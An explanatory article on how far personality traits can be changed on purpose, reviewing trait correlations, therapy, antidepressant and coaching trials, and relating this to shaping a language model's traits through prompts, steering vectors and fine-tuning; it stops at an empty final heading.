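# Changing personality traits on purpose: what trials in people suggest for shaping a language model's character

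## What a trait profile is and what it means to change one trait

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. A trait profile is a person's levels on all the traits a test measures. Recent trials suggest that these levels are easier to change than psychologists once thought. In some of the trials, people chose one of their own traits and tried to change it. AI researchers now similarly raise or lower a trait in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and measure the effects. In a model, a trait is a tendency that shows across many prompts (the texts that users or developers give the model). The term implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

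A developer may want a model to be warmer towards its users, or more conscientious in its work, with nothing else changed. That may not be possible. A warmer model might also become more talkative or less careful, and the warmth might wear off. Psychologists face the same questions when a shy person tries to become more outgoing, and they have been collecting evidence for longer on whether the chosen trait changes alone and whether the change lasts.

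### Five traits, and the levels above and below them

Most personality research uses the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and diligence, and extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness is roughly kindness and trust. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxiety, anger and low mood, and many researchers report its opposite, emotional stability.

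These categories are broad, so psychologists split each into narrower traits called facets, and the number of facets depends on the test. The Big Five Inventory-2 has three facets per trait and four statements per facet, for a total of 60 statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* to study people who were trying to change a trait. Another common test, the IPIP-NEO, has six facets per trait (*Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*).

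A trait score is an average of its facet scores, so different changes in the facets can produce the same change in the trait score. If one person's sociability rises by 0.6 points on a five-point scale while the other two facets of extraversion stay the same, their extraversion score rises by 0.2 points. If another person rises by 0.2 points on all three facets, their extraversion score also rises by 0.2 points.

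Below facets are nuances, traits so narrow that a single questionnaire item picks each one out. In *Nuanced HEXACO*, Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested whether what is peculiar to one item is just noise, using data from 10,958 people in six countries and a six-trait rival of the Big Five. They removed from each item everything it shared with the facets and the broad traits. Among the 882 people who took the test twice, two years apart, the remainders still correlated at a median of .39 between the two occasions, or .94 after correction for measurement error. Twin data gave the same remainders a median heritability of .16. Earlier work on Big Five items had found much the same, so nuances look real.

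Warmth, the first item on the developer's wish list, is not one of the Big Five traits. In Appendix H of their compilation on intelligence and personality, Stanek and Ones (2023) treat it as a compound of extraversion and agreeableness, while the IPIP-NEO puts being socially warm under friendliness, a facet of extraversion alone. A developer who asks only for warmth therefore has to decide, before measuring anything, which changes in these traits count as the goal and which as side effects.

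Psychologists proposed two broader factors above the Big Five, called metatraits, because the five traits correlate. J. M. Digman reported the pattern in 1997. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) found it again in a university sample of 245 people and a community sample of 222, and gave the factors their current names. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines extraversion and openness.

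### How strongly the five traits correlate

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two traits have no linear relation. The standard correlations between the Big Five traits come from *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), which pooled 212 samples totalling 144,117 people. The pool included the peer-reviewed articles published internationally between 2000 and 2008 that reported these correlations, and about two thirds of the studies used mainstream tests, according to *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021). The table below gives the full set as reprinted in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017). The last column gives the range that should contain the middle 80 per cent of true correlations across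 different samples.

| Pair of traits | Observed | Corrected | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | .31 | .43 | .26 to .61 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −.32 | −.43 | −.69 to −.16 |
| Openness and extraversion | .31 | .43 | .30 to .57 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −.26 | −.36 | −.55 to −.17 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −.26 | −.36 | −.48 to −.23 |
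| Conscientiousness and extraversion | .21 | .29 | .06 to .52 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | .18 | .26 | .01 to .50 |
| Openness and agreeableness | .14 | .21 | .01 to .41 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | .14 | .20 | −.06 to .46 |
| Openness and neuroticism | −.12 | −.17 | −.36 to .02 |

The correlation of .43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness is a corrected figure. The questionnaire scores correlated at .31. Measurement error weakens a correlation, so statisticians correct for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. With reliabilities of .76 and .81, this raises .31 to about .40. Most of the remaining increase to .43 comes from a correction for samples that vary less than the population does.

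Even .43 is modest, since two traits with that correlation share less than a fifth of their variance. But the five traits can't be treated as independent. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a book chapter on the idea that a single general factor sits above both metatraits, reports that a model with five uncorrelated traits fitted none of 21 datasets, scoring about 0 on fit indices where 1 is perfect. The model failed even though test designers often choose items to keep the traits separate.

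### Why a correlation does not predict the result of a push

Suppose an intervention raises the average conscientiousness score from 3.4 to 3.7 on a test with a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, of 0.6. Dividing the change by the standard deviation gives the effect size, written *d*, which is 0.5 here. Researchers use *d* to compare changes on tests with different scales. A change of this size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile.

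What happens to agreeableness? It depends on where the push acts.

An intervention that raises conscientiousness might do so by acting on something conscientiousness shares with agreeableness, such as the broader factor called stability. In the best-fitting model in the 2017 paper by van der Linden and colleagues, stability's link to conscientiousness is .63, to agreeableness .58 and to neuroticism −.67. If these numbers describe causes, raising conscientiousness by 0.5 through stability requires raising stability by 0.5 ÷ .63, or about 0.79. Agreeableness then rises by .58 × 0.79, or 0.46, which is nearly as much as conscientiousness, and neuroticism falls by 0.53.

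The push may instead act on conscientiousness alone, as when a person learns to keep a calendar. Agreeableness then does not change, and the correlation of .43 between the two traits across the population stays the same.

| Change in standard deviations | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push acts on stability | +0.50 | +0.46 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 |
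| Push acts on conscientiousness only | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from the correlations | +0.50 | +0.22 | −0.22 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

The bottom row, which multiplies each corrected correlation by 0.5, matches neither of the cases above it. It correctly estimates how much more agreeable, on average, people are if they already happen to be half a standard deviation more conscientious than the rest. Some of these people are conscientious because they are high in stability, and others for unrelated reasons, since stability accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness in this model (.63 squared). The forecast averages over both groups, but an intervention need not act on both sources of conscientiousness.

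All of this assumes that stability is a cause, which is disputed. A model fitted to correlations cannot establish whether it is, and some psychologists attribute much of the overlap between traits to people who rate themselves well on everything.

A push could also lower agreeableness. Someone who works longer hours may have less patience left for colleagues, even if hard-working people are on the whole nicer than others. The relation between two characteristics within one person is sometimes the opposite of the relation between people. Height and weight, the example in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, rise together in both cases, since taller people weigh more and a child who grows taller also gets heavier. Personality traits are less consistent. *It depends how you look at it*, by Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian, followed 115 managers at three large Australian companies for three weeks. Five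 times each working day, the managers rated how tense, frustrated or sad they felt and how hard and how systematically they were working. Between managers, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated negatively, at −.45 by questionnaire and −.26 by each manager's average over the three weeks. Within a manager, from one moment to the next, the average relation was positive, at .11, and for 72 per cent of the managers it was zero or above.

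An effect of .11 is small, and momentary states at work are not traits. The study also did not establish causation. As Beckmann and colleagues point out, hard, concentrated work may simply feel bad. But the relationship changed sign within the same data, so differences in the questionnaires cannot explain the change. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a similar comparison by Fisher and colleagues in six samples. Fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, but the within-person correlation varied, and a small portion of individuals were more inclined to approach a situation when they were afraid.

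Even a within-person correlation doesn't show that changing one trait will change another. To find that out, researchers have to try to change one trait and then measure every trait, including the ones they didn't intend to change.

### Measuring the change and its spillover

The target trait is the trait an intervention is meant to change. Spillover is any change the intervention causes in a trait it did not target. Showing that an intervention caused a change requires a comparison group, because scores drift when people take a test twice. Olaru and colleagues, for instance, compared people working on one trait with people in the same programme who were working on another. A follow-up is a measurement taken some time after an intervention ends, and it is needed to tell whether a change lasts. In the same study, participants took the test at the start and end of a three-month coaching programme,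 and again three months later.

For comparing studies it helps to have one number for spillover. The spillover ratio is the average absolute change in the untargeted traits divided by the absolute change in the target trait, with every change in standard deviations:

Conscientiousness, the target trait, changes by +0.50. Agreeableness changes by +0.20, neuroticism by −0.10 and extraversion by +0.10, while openness does not change. The spillover ratio is the average size of the changes in the four other traits, ignoring sign, divided by the change in the target. Here it is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) ÷ 4 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20.

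So for each unit of intended change, the other traits moved by a fifth of a unit on average. In the example above, the ratio is about 0.50 for the push on stability and 0 for the push on conscientiousness alone.

The ratio ignores direction, so a welcome fall in neuroticism counts the same as an unwelcome rise. It also uses an average, which can obscure a large shift in one trait if the other three stayed still. Measurement error inflates the ratio, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once absolute values are taken. If each trait's change has a standard error of 0.10, chance alone produces an average absolute change of about 0.08 in traits that did not really change. With a target change of 0.50, that gives a ratio of 0.16, so a small study can report spillover where there was none. The ratio is also meaningless when the target trait hardly changes, because dividing by a number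 near zero makes it huge.

The spillover ratio is easy to confuse with leakage, a measure from AI research. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, describe leakage as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but they compute it from correlations. A trait that rises by only a hundredth of a point at every step, in perfect correlation with the target, would get the maximum leakage score but add almost nothing to the spillover ratio.

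In a study of people, the standard deviation used to calculate an effect size comes from the participants. A single model has no such population, so a researcher might use the spread among human test-takers, among different models, or among one model's answers to different prompts. Each choice gives a different value of *d* for the same change.

### Three ways to shift a language model's traits

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These computations depend on the model's weights, which are billions of stored numbers. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights little by little until it predicts a vast body of text well, then train it further to be an assistant that answers questions. As the model processes a text, it also produces intermediate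 numbers called activations, which are different for each text.

Each of these is a place to intervene, and Blas and colleagues list earlier attempts at all of them. The simplest is the prompt, where a developer writes an instruction such as "you are a warm and patient assistant" ahead of the user's text. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged and works by being part of the text that the model continues.

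A steering vector is a direction in the model's activations that researchers associate with a trait. They usually find it by comparing the activations on text that expresses the trait with those on text that expresses its opposite. While the model writes, they multiply the vector by a strength they choose and add it to the activations. A larger strength should produce more of the trait, and a negative one less.

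Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers train the model further, for example on many conversations in which an assistant behaves warmly. The new weights then apply to every conversation, so no instruction or vector is needed.

These differences affect what a follow-up can measure. A steering vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so once researchers stop adding it, no effect remains to fade in a new conversation. For a prompt, the natural follow-up is to test for the trait late in a long conversation, many pages after the instruction. A fine-tuned model does not change with time alone, so the follow-up is to test whether the trait remains after the next round of training.

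## Therapy and drug trials that also changed personality

Most of the evidence on changing people's traits comes from clinical treatments that usually had another aim. Researchers testing a therapy for depression or anxiety often gave patients a personality questionnaire before and after treatment, but it was one of many measures and they paid little attention to the answers. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) averaged the results of 207 studies, most of them of this kind, in a meta-analysis. The studies were published between 1959 and 2013 and included more than 20,000 people, according to *A little discussed effect of therapy* (Jarrett, 2017).

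### How much changed, and how fast

Trait scores improved by an average of *d* = .37 over about 24 weeks, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile. *The Policy Relevance of Personality Traits*, by Bleidorn, Hill and colleagues, reports that neuroticism fell by half a standard deviation. Extraversion rose by less. In a summary for clinical psychologists, Roberts describes the changes in the other traits, except openness, as small but statistically significant.

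Half a standard deviation in a few months is a large change for a personality trait. According to Roberts, about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by roughly half as much as it rises over an adult life. That comparison depends on how much people change as they age, and estimates differ. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* puts neuroticism at age 90 only 0.40 standard deviations below its level at 15, which is a smaller change than the one from a course of therapy. But 0.40 is the net change, and neuroticism rises at some ages and falls at others, so the drop between youth and middle age may well be larger.

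Roberts reports that most of the change came in the first month of treatment and little came after the third month, while Jarrett says the change levelled off at eight weeks. Both conclusions come from comparing studies with treatments of different lengths. Patients with harder problems may stay in treatment longer, which would make the later weeks look less effective than they were.

Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and those in treatment for substance use changed least. The type of therapy made little difference, but the studies were too small to say much about that. They had 91 participants on average, and Roberts estimates that detecting a plausible gap of *d* = 0.20 between two therapies would take 400. (A standard calculation asks for nearly 400 in each group.)

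Most of the 207 studies were not experiments, so they can't establish on their own that treatment caused the change. People tend to seek help when they are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, so the difference between patients before and after treatment includes some ordinary recovery. In the few experiments, which randomly assigned people to treatment or a comparison group, the treated groups still changed more than the comparison groups.

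Results outside trials are much less favorable. Chow, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Therapy experience in naturalistic observational studies is associated with negative changes*, followed two samples, of 1,270 and 5,217 people. They compared people who had been in therapy with people who had not but seemed equally likely to go. Those who had been in therapy had become more neurotic and less conscientious. Therapy may work less well in ordinary practice than in trials, but this kind of matching can account only for what the researchers measured. If a divorce leads someone to start therapy between two questionnaires, changes caused by the divorce can be mistaken for effects of the therapy.

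### Which traits moved together

Few of these treatments were aimed at a particular trait. Neuroticism comes closest to being a target, because it is "for the most part" what therapists are there to treat, according to Roberts in the University of Illinois' *Counseling, antidepressants change personality (for the better), team reports*. If neuroticism counts as the target, changes in the other four traits are spillover. We can predict that spillover from either the correlations or the model of stability in the previous section. The table starts from a fall of 0.50 in neuroticism.

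| Trait | Push acts on stability | Forecast from the correlations | Found in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.50 | −0.50 | about −0.5, the largest change |
| Extraversion | 0 | +0.18 | second largest |
| Conscientiousness | +0.47 | +0.22 | small |
| Agreeableness | +0.43 | +0.18 | small |
| Openness | 0 | +0.09 | no reliable change |

The results look more like what the correlations predict than like the effect of increasing stability, which would have raised conscientiousness and agreeableness almost as much as it lowered neuroticism, and left extraversion unchanged. However, the correlations predict a larger change in conscientiousness than in extraversion, and the reverse happened.

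These results are weak evidence that changing one trait changes another. A therapist who helps an anxious patient worry less may also send that patient to parties as an exercise. The exercise would then raise extraversion even if neuroticism stayed the same. Average scores on both traits can also improve without any patient changing on both, if half become calmer and the other half more outgoing.

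Which traits change also depends on the treatment, and no single set seems to change whenever a treatment helps. Bleidorn and colleagues cite a mindfulness course for medical students that changed conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, which together make up the broader trait called stability. A social-skills course for people recovering from substance abuse raised the same three, while cognitive training for older adults changed openness. Juchem, Bendau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 intervention studies in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)* and found mostly lower neuroticism and higher conscientiousness, with mixed results for extraversion.

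### Better mood or a changed personality

All of this assumes that the questionnaires detected a change in personality. A depressed person who reads "I often feel tense" or "I enjoy being with people" may answer based on the past few weeks rather than their whole life. When the depression lifts, their answers change, and the trait appears to have changed even if it hasn't. Clinical researchers call this apparent change a state artifact.

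The order in which the traits moved fits this reading well. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, which compares a hallucinogen with an antidepressant, describes neuroticism as very close to the emotional core of depression. Introversion overlaps with other symptoms, such as loss of pleasure and social withdrawal. If low mood lifted, neuroticism should therefore change first and extraversion next, as they did. Jarrett argues that because some traits failed to improve, patients were not just describing themselves more favourably on every trait. That is right, but improved mood could still have changed how they answered questions about the traits that overlap with depression.

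The speed of the change also gives some support to the idea that the trait scores reflected mood. Bleidorn and colleagues think that traits change from the bottom up, as people act differently often enough to form habits and then come to see themselves differently. A month seems short for that, but a mood can easily lift in that time. Olaru and colleagues cite a four-week programme for patients with substance-use problems in which stress, depression and trait scores all changed greatly and quickly. Roberts takes the speed as a sign that existing theories of traits are wrong. It may be, but a change in mood could also explain it.

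The best test would track mood and traits in the same patients and check whether one accounts for the other. Too few of the 207 studies had the data, so Roberts and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. Treated groups changed more than controls, but they would also have done so if the treatment had only improved their mood. The changes lasted well beyond the end of therapy, which is evidence against a temporary change in mood but weaker evidence against a lasting recovery from depression. The studies of people who were not ill are stronger evidence, because their traits changed even though they had no illness to recover from. There were only a handful of these studies, and most were short. Roberts and colleagues call none of the tests definitive and conclude "tentatively" that therapy changes traits.

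A third possibility falls between the two readings. Illness may really have made a patient more neurotic, and treatment may then restore the patient's earlier personality. Jarrett reports that Roberts and colleagues left this possibility open.

### The paroxetine trial

*Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) measured both depression and personality in a randomised trial of 240 adults with moderate to severe depression. The researchers assigned 120 to paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy, a talking treatment that works on patients' habits of thought. Paroxetine is an SSRI, a type of antidepressant that makes more of the chemical messenger serotonin available in the brain. For eight weeks neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew which pills contained the drug. Clinicians rated the patients' depression on the Hamilton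 scale, and the patients filled in a short Big Five questionnaire.

The placebo group's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that personality scores changed only because mood improved. Depression scores in this group fell by 1.2 standard deviations, a large improvement, but neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and extraversion rose by only 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. If low mood had been distorting their answers, these patients should have described themselves quite differently once they felt better.

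Paroxetine changed patients' personalities more than placebo did. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (Schalet, Tang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the placebo reproduced 75 per cent of the drug group's improvement in depression but only 23 per cent of its fall in neuroticism. These figures imply that neuroticism fell by about 0.8 standard deviations on the drug. When Tang and colleagues compared patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, both significant differences. But once the researchers controlled for the change in either trait, the drug's advantage in relieving depression was no longer significant.

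Cognitive therapy gave a less clear result, though it changed both traits more than the placebo did. According to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*, the gain in extraversion remained significant after controlling for depression, but the fall in neuroticism did not (*p* = .14). With 60 patients in each of these groups, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The neuroticism result still matters because that trait changed most in the meta-analysis, much of which concerns talking therapies. The trial's strongest evidence that the trait changes reflect more than improved mood therefore comes from a drug, and may not apply to therapy.

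The statistical control is open to a reasonable objection, because as many as 11 of the 17 symptoms on the Hamilton scale are bodily ones, such as poor sleep, fatigue and loss of appetite, and the neuroticism questionnaire covers none of them. Two patients with the same Hamilton score could differ a good deal in how sad or anxious they feel. To address this, Schalet and colleagues reanalyzed data from the 131 patients on paroxetine or placebo who had completed all the symptom scales, separating psychological symptoms from bodily ones. On the Hamilton scale, psychological symptoms improved more with paroxetine than with placebo (*d* = 0.74), while the difference for bodily symptoms was smaller and not significant (*d* = 0.23). Part of what had looked like a special effect on personality could therefore have been an effect on sadness and worry.

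Improvement in symptoms explains part of paroxetine's effect on neuroticism, but apparently not all of it. When the researchers controlled for psychological symptoms on three scales at once, paroxetine still lowered neuroticism more than the placebo did (*d* = 0.53). Patients filled in one of these scales, a measure of anxiety, themselves, so differences between clinicians' and patients' ratings are unlikely to explain the whole result. Some doubt remains, because symptom scales measure mood imperfectly, and controlling for them removes only some of mood's influence. Matching patients by how much they improved also gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because people who get much better on a placebo may differ from those who get equally better on a drug.

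Two further results from the trial suggest the personality change was real, though both are weaker evidence than they first appear. Placebo patients could switch to paroxetine after week eight, and their traits then changed much more than before, but by then they knew what they were taking. Among patients who had responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen further were less likely to relapse into depression. Roberts sees this as a hint that treatment works by changing personality, but these patients may also have recovered more completely. Among patients who responded to cognitive therapy, the fall in neuroticism did not predict relapse.

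### Later trials

If SSRIs act on neuroticism directly, we might expect them to lower it even in people who are not depressed. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a randomised trial of another SSRI in healthy people with a parent, sibling or child who had suffered from depression. The drug had no major direct effect on neuroticism. This is only weak evidence against Tang and colleagues' interpretation, because the volunteers' neuroticism was low to medium to begin with and so had less room to fall.

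In other studies, mood and trait scores diverged. In *Moderating factors in psilocybin-assisted treatment affecting mood and personality*, average anxiety fell from 4.6 to 2.8 points after people took psilocybin, the hallucinogen in "magic mushrooms", but rose to 3.8 three months later. Neuroticism fell from 27.1 to 24.2 and then to 23.7. If the neuroticism questionnaire measured only current mood, its scores should have risen again along with anxiety. However, the rise in anxiety was not statistically significant, and everyone in the study knew they had taken the drug.

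*Neuroticism and Extraversion are modifiable by treatment* (2024) covers people with a first episode of psychosis or at high risk of one. Neuroticism fell by the end of treatment and was still lower at both follow-ups, and extraversion had risen six months later. But patients given a new form of therapy changed no more than those given the usual treatment, so the trial does not show that the new therapy caused the change. The analysis also controlled only for symptoms at the start, so it is unclear how much of the fall in neuroticism came from symptoms easing later.

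Almost all the trait scores in the meta-analysis are patients' self-reports. Observer reports, in which friends or relatives rate the patient, would be a useful check because the patient's mood doesn't directly affect the observer's answers. Roberts told Live Science's *New You* that an ideal study would include them, along with random assignment and several years of follow-up. But a friend who has watched someone stay in bed for a month may also mistake symptoms of the illness for personality traits.

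## Trials in which people set out to change a chosen trait

Healthy volunteers offer a cleaner test than patients, and they are easy to find. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 85 to 95 per cent of people say on questionnaires that they would like more of each socially desirable Big Five trait. When researchers simply ask people whether they would change anything about their personality, about two thirds name something. Psychologists use the term "volitional change" for changing one's own traits on purpose.

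### Goals, plans and completed tasks

In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) ran two 16-week experiments in which students took a personality test every week. Students who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to gain more of it than students who didn't. This is only a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign what people want. However, a study by Robinson and others, which Hudson and colleagues cite, found no link between people's goals and how they changed over a year.

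Hudson and Fraley randomly chose which students got help with planning. Each week in the first experiment, half of the 135 students listed three ways to bring about the change they wanted. Jarrett (2015), in *You can change your personality at will*, reports that these students changed less than the others, probably because their plans were so vague. The website Good Medicine quotes plans such as "learn to love myself more" and "stay organized". In the second experiment, half of 151 students named a specific step, such as phoning a particular friend to suggest lunch, and wrote plans of the form "if I'm in situation X, then I will do Y". Their extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability rose slightly more than the control group's.

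Specific plans may work where vague ones don't, but Hudson and Fraley never randomised students between the two kinds of plan. They changed the plans from one experiment to the next, along with other things, such as how often they checked that students still had the same goals. By 2018 Hudson and his new co-authors were saying that the intervention had failed to replicate in one of the two studies.

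In their own study, they tested whether adopting a goal is enough to change a trait or whether people also have to act on it. They followed 377 students in personality psychology courses at two American universities for 15 weeks. The students chose the traits they wanted to work on, two on average, and each week accepted one to four "challenges" from a list of 50 per trait. One of the easiest for conscientiousness was tidying the icons on a phone's home screen, and one of the hardest for extraversion was organising a meet-up around a hobby. For emotional stability the researchers mostly set indirect tasks, such as exercise, meditation and keeping a journal, because few people can act on an instruction to stop feeling angry. A week after accepting the challenges, the students reported how often they had done each one.

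Students who completed more challenges changed more. The statistical model predicts that a student who completed two extraversion challenges a week would gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, or about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. A student who completed none would lose about 0.14 standard deviations. Conscientiousness and emotional stability followed the same pattern. The estimate for agreeableness was similar but too uncertain to count as a finding. Students who completed more openness challenges gained less openness. Harder challenges did not consistently work better than easy ones.

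Hudson and colleagues also report that accepting challenges without completing them seemed to backfire. This result deserves less weight because the numbers of challenges accepted and completed correlated at .83 to .94, depending on the trait, so few students accepted many challenges without completing many. The decline appeared for every trait except openness, but it also disappeared for all four when the researchers analyzed accepted challenges on their own.

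The larger problem is that nobody randomly assigned students to complete their challenges. A student having a good term may introduce herself to more strangers and describe herself as more outgoing, even if the challenges had no effect.

### Whether people have to want the change

In 2021 Nathan Hudson tested whether an intervention can work on people who did not choose it. *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, a release from his university, SMU, describes two four-month studies. In the first, Hudson randomly assigned 175 students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability and let them pick their own tasks. In the second, more than 400 students chose a trait, but half unknowingly received tasks for a different one.

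Conscientiousness rose in students who completed more of the tasks meant to raise it, even if they had not chosen the trait and did not know what the tasks were for. Emotional stability rose only in students who had chosen to work on it and had received an effective intervention, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Which Personality Traits Can Be Improved Without Personal Motivation?*. For students who had not chosen it, the tasks either had no effect on emotional stability or lowered it.

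Hudson suspects that people can become more conscientious through mechanical acts, such as cleaning a room or using a calendar, however they feel about doing them. But writing in a journal may calm people only if they do it to calm down.

Conscientiousness scores may have risen only because the tasks resemble the questionnaire. A student who has tidied her desk every week for four months can truthfully rate herself higher on keeping things in order, whether or not she will stay tidy once the tasks stop. But the students who did not know the purpose of their tasks are the closest this literature comes to a blind trial. They had less reason than most participants to report the change the researcher hoped for, and their conscientiousness still rose.

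### Three months with a smartphone coach

In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (2021), Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues tested an app called PEACH, short for "personality coach", in a much larger trial of 1,523 German-speaking adults in Switzerland. They excluded anyone who was in psychiatric treatment or failed a mental health screening. Each participant chose one trait to raise or lower, then exchanged messages with a chatbot twice a day for three months.

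According to figures reprinted by MindBlog (2021), most people chose to become less neurotic (26.7 per cent), more conscientious (26.1 per cent) or more extraverted (24.6 per cent). More people chose to become less agreeable (6.4 per cent) than more agreeable (4.1 per cent).

People who wanted more of a trait reported a rise of *d* = 0.52, and people who wanted less of one reported a fall of 0.58. Both changes are about as large as the fall in neuroticism that Roberts and colleagues found in their review of mostly clinical treatments.

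The trial's control group changed less than the people being coached, but it started the same programme after only a month. Random assignment can therefore show that coaching made a difference in the first month. After that there was no uncoached group, so the changes measured over the full three months include any change that would have happened without the app.

Stieger and colleagues also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants, which almost none of the clinical studies had done. These observers reported a change in people who wanted to increase a trait (*d* = 0.35) and a smaller, non-significant change in people who wanted to decrease one (*d* = −0.22).

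The second result may have more to do with neuroticism than with decreasing a trait. About 70 per cent of the people who chose to decrease a trait chose neuroticism, and Hudson and colleagues point out that it is among the hardest traits for others to see because it mainly concerns private feelings. A friend can more easily notice that someone has started going to parties than that she has stopped worrying at night.

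The observers' ratings are the best evidence that PEACH changed more than people's descriptions of themselves, but they are not fully independent. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), the plan for the trial, includes an exercise in which participants tell friends and family about their goal and recruit them as a "change team", so some of the observers may well have known what change to expect.

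### What the coaching consists of

PEACH uses four general ingredients from research on why psychotherapy works, rather than a separate theory for each trait. It has short exercises built around each ingredient.

The coach first draws participants' attention to the gap between their actual and desired personalities. Participants write down the pros and cons of how they behave now and how they would like to behave, and imagine a future in which they have already changed. Feedback on their progress then reminds them of the gap. The idea is that people try harder when they can see how far they have to go.

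Seeing the gap can also discourage people, so the coach has them draw on strengths they already have. They do this through the change team and by keeping a diary of things that went well or that they can rely on. Both are meant to persuade them that the change is feasible.

Reflection is the third ingredient. Participants learn how personality can change, watch how other people handle situations that they themselves find difficult, and look for what triggers their habits. Someone who wants to be less irritable might discover that she snaps at people mainly when she is late. Participants also review their failures so that they do not give up after one bad day.

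Finally, people practise the new behaviour in the hope that it becomes a habit. They write if-then plans like those in Hudson and Fraley's second experiment, and take on tasks that gradually move them outside their comfort zone.

It is unclear which of these ingredients matter. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) analysed weekly reports from 679 PEACH users who wanted to become more emotionally stable, conscientious or extraverted. The users rated how much they had drawn on strengths, gained insight and practised, but not how aware they were of the gap. The three ratings rose and fell together so closely that the researchers had to treat them as a single factor. When a person's score on that factor rose, their extraversion or emotional stability tended to be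 higher the following week. The abstract reports no such effect for conscientiousness, which is odd because that is the trait Hudson found people could change by going through the motions.

Other programmes also combine several methods, so they don't help to show what each method contributes. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A systematic review of volitional personality change research*, coded the methods used to produce 19 effects. All 19 came from programmes that taught people about personality, 18 from programmes that set goals and 16 from programmes that pointed out the gap between people's current and desired traits. To find out what practice adds, for example, researchers would have to randomise people to the same programme with or without it.

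### The average effect, and what to compare it with

Haehner and colleagues also pooled the immediate results of seven intervention studies, including PEACH. The 26 effects average 0.22 standard deviations in the desired direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The table gives the estimates from the review's supplement.

| Trait | Number of effects | Average change (*d*) | 95% interval |
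|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Neuroticism (reduction) | 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Openness | 5 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| All traits | 26 | 0.22 | 0.005 to 0.43 |

The interval for all traits together only just excludes zero. The data for single traits are too sparse for their ranking to mean much. The estimate for extraversion looks the most secure, but it comes from only three effects. The estimate for neuroticism is nearly as large, but its interval runs from a modest change in the wrong direction to a very large one in the right direction. A test for publication bias found none, but it could easily have missed some with only seven studies.

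For comparison with the 0.22, Haehner and colleagues estimated that people change by 0.04 over three months through ordinary ageing, and by 0.14 if they want to change but receive no help. On these figures, people who want to change do so more than they would through ageing alone, and those who receive an intervention change more still.

Both comparison figures are rougher than they look. The 0.04 comes from a 2022 meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, in which the average gap between two tests was more than four years. Haehner and colleagues put three months into its formula:

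0.072 + 0.008 × (0.25 − 4.228) = 0.040

But the same formula gives 0.038 for a gap of zero months. Most of the 0.04 therefore comes from extending a straight line well beyond the usual range of the data, and almost none of it estimates the effect of three months of ageing.

The 0.14 comes from studies that Hudson and others pooled in 2020, and describes people whose desire to change is one standard deviation above average. About 0.08 of it is change that everyone in those studies showed, whatever they wanted, which leaves 0.06 for the desire itself. For two of the five traits, people with a stronger desire to change changed slightly less.

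If the 0.22 also includes general change, as a before-and-after figure would, an intervention adds about 0.08 to the 0.14 that motivated people achieve on their own. Even this difference is uncertain, because 0.14 is well within the interval around 0.22. The seven studies are good evidence that the scores of people who enter these programmes change somewhat, but much weaker evidence that the programmes cause the change.

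### When the waiting list changes too

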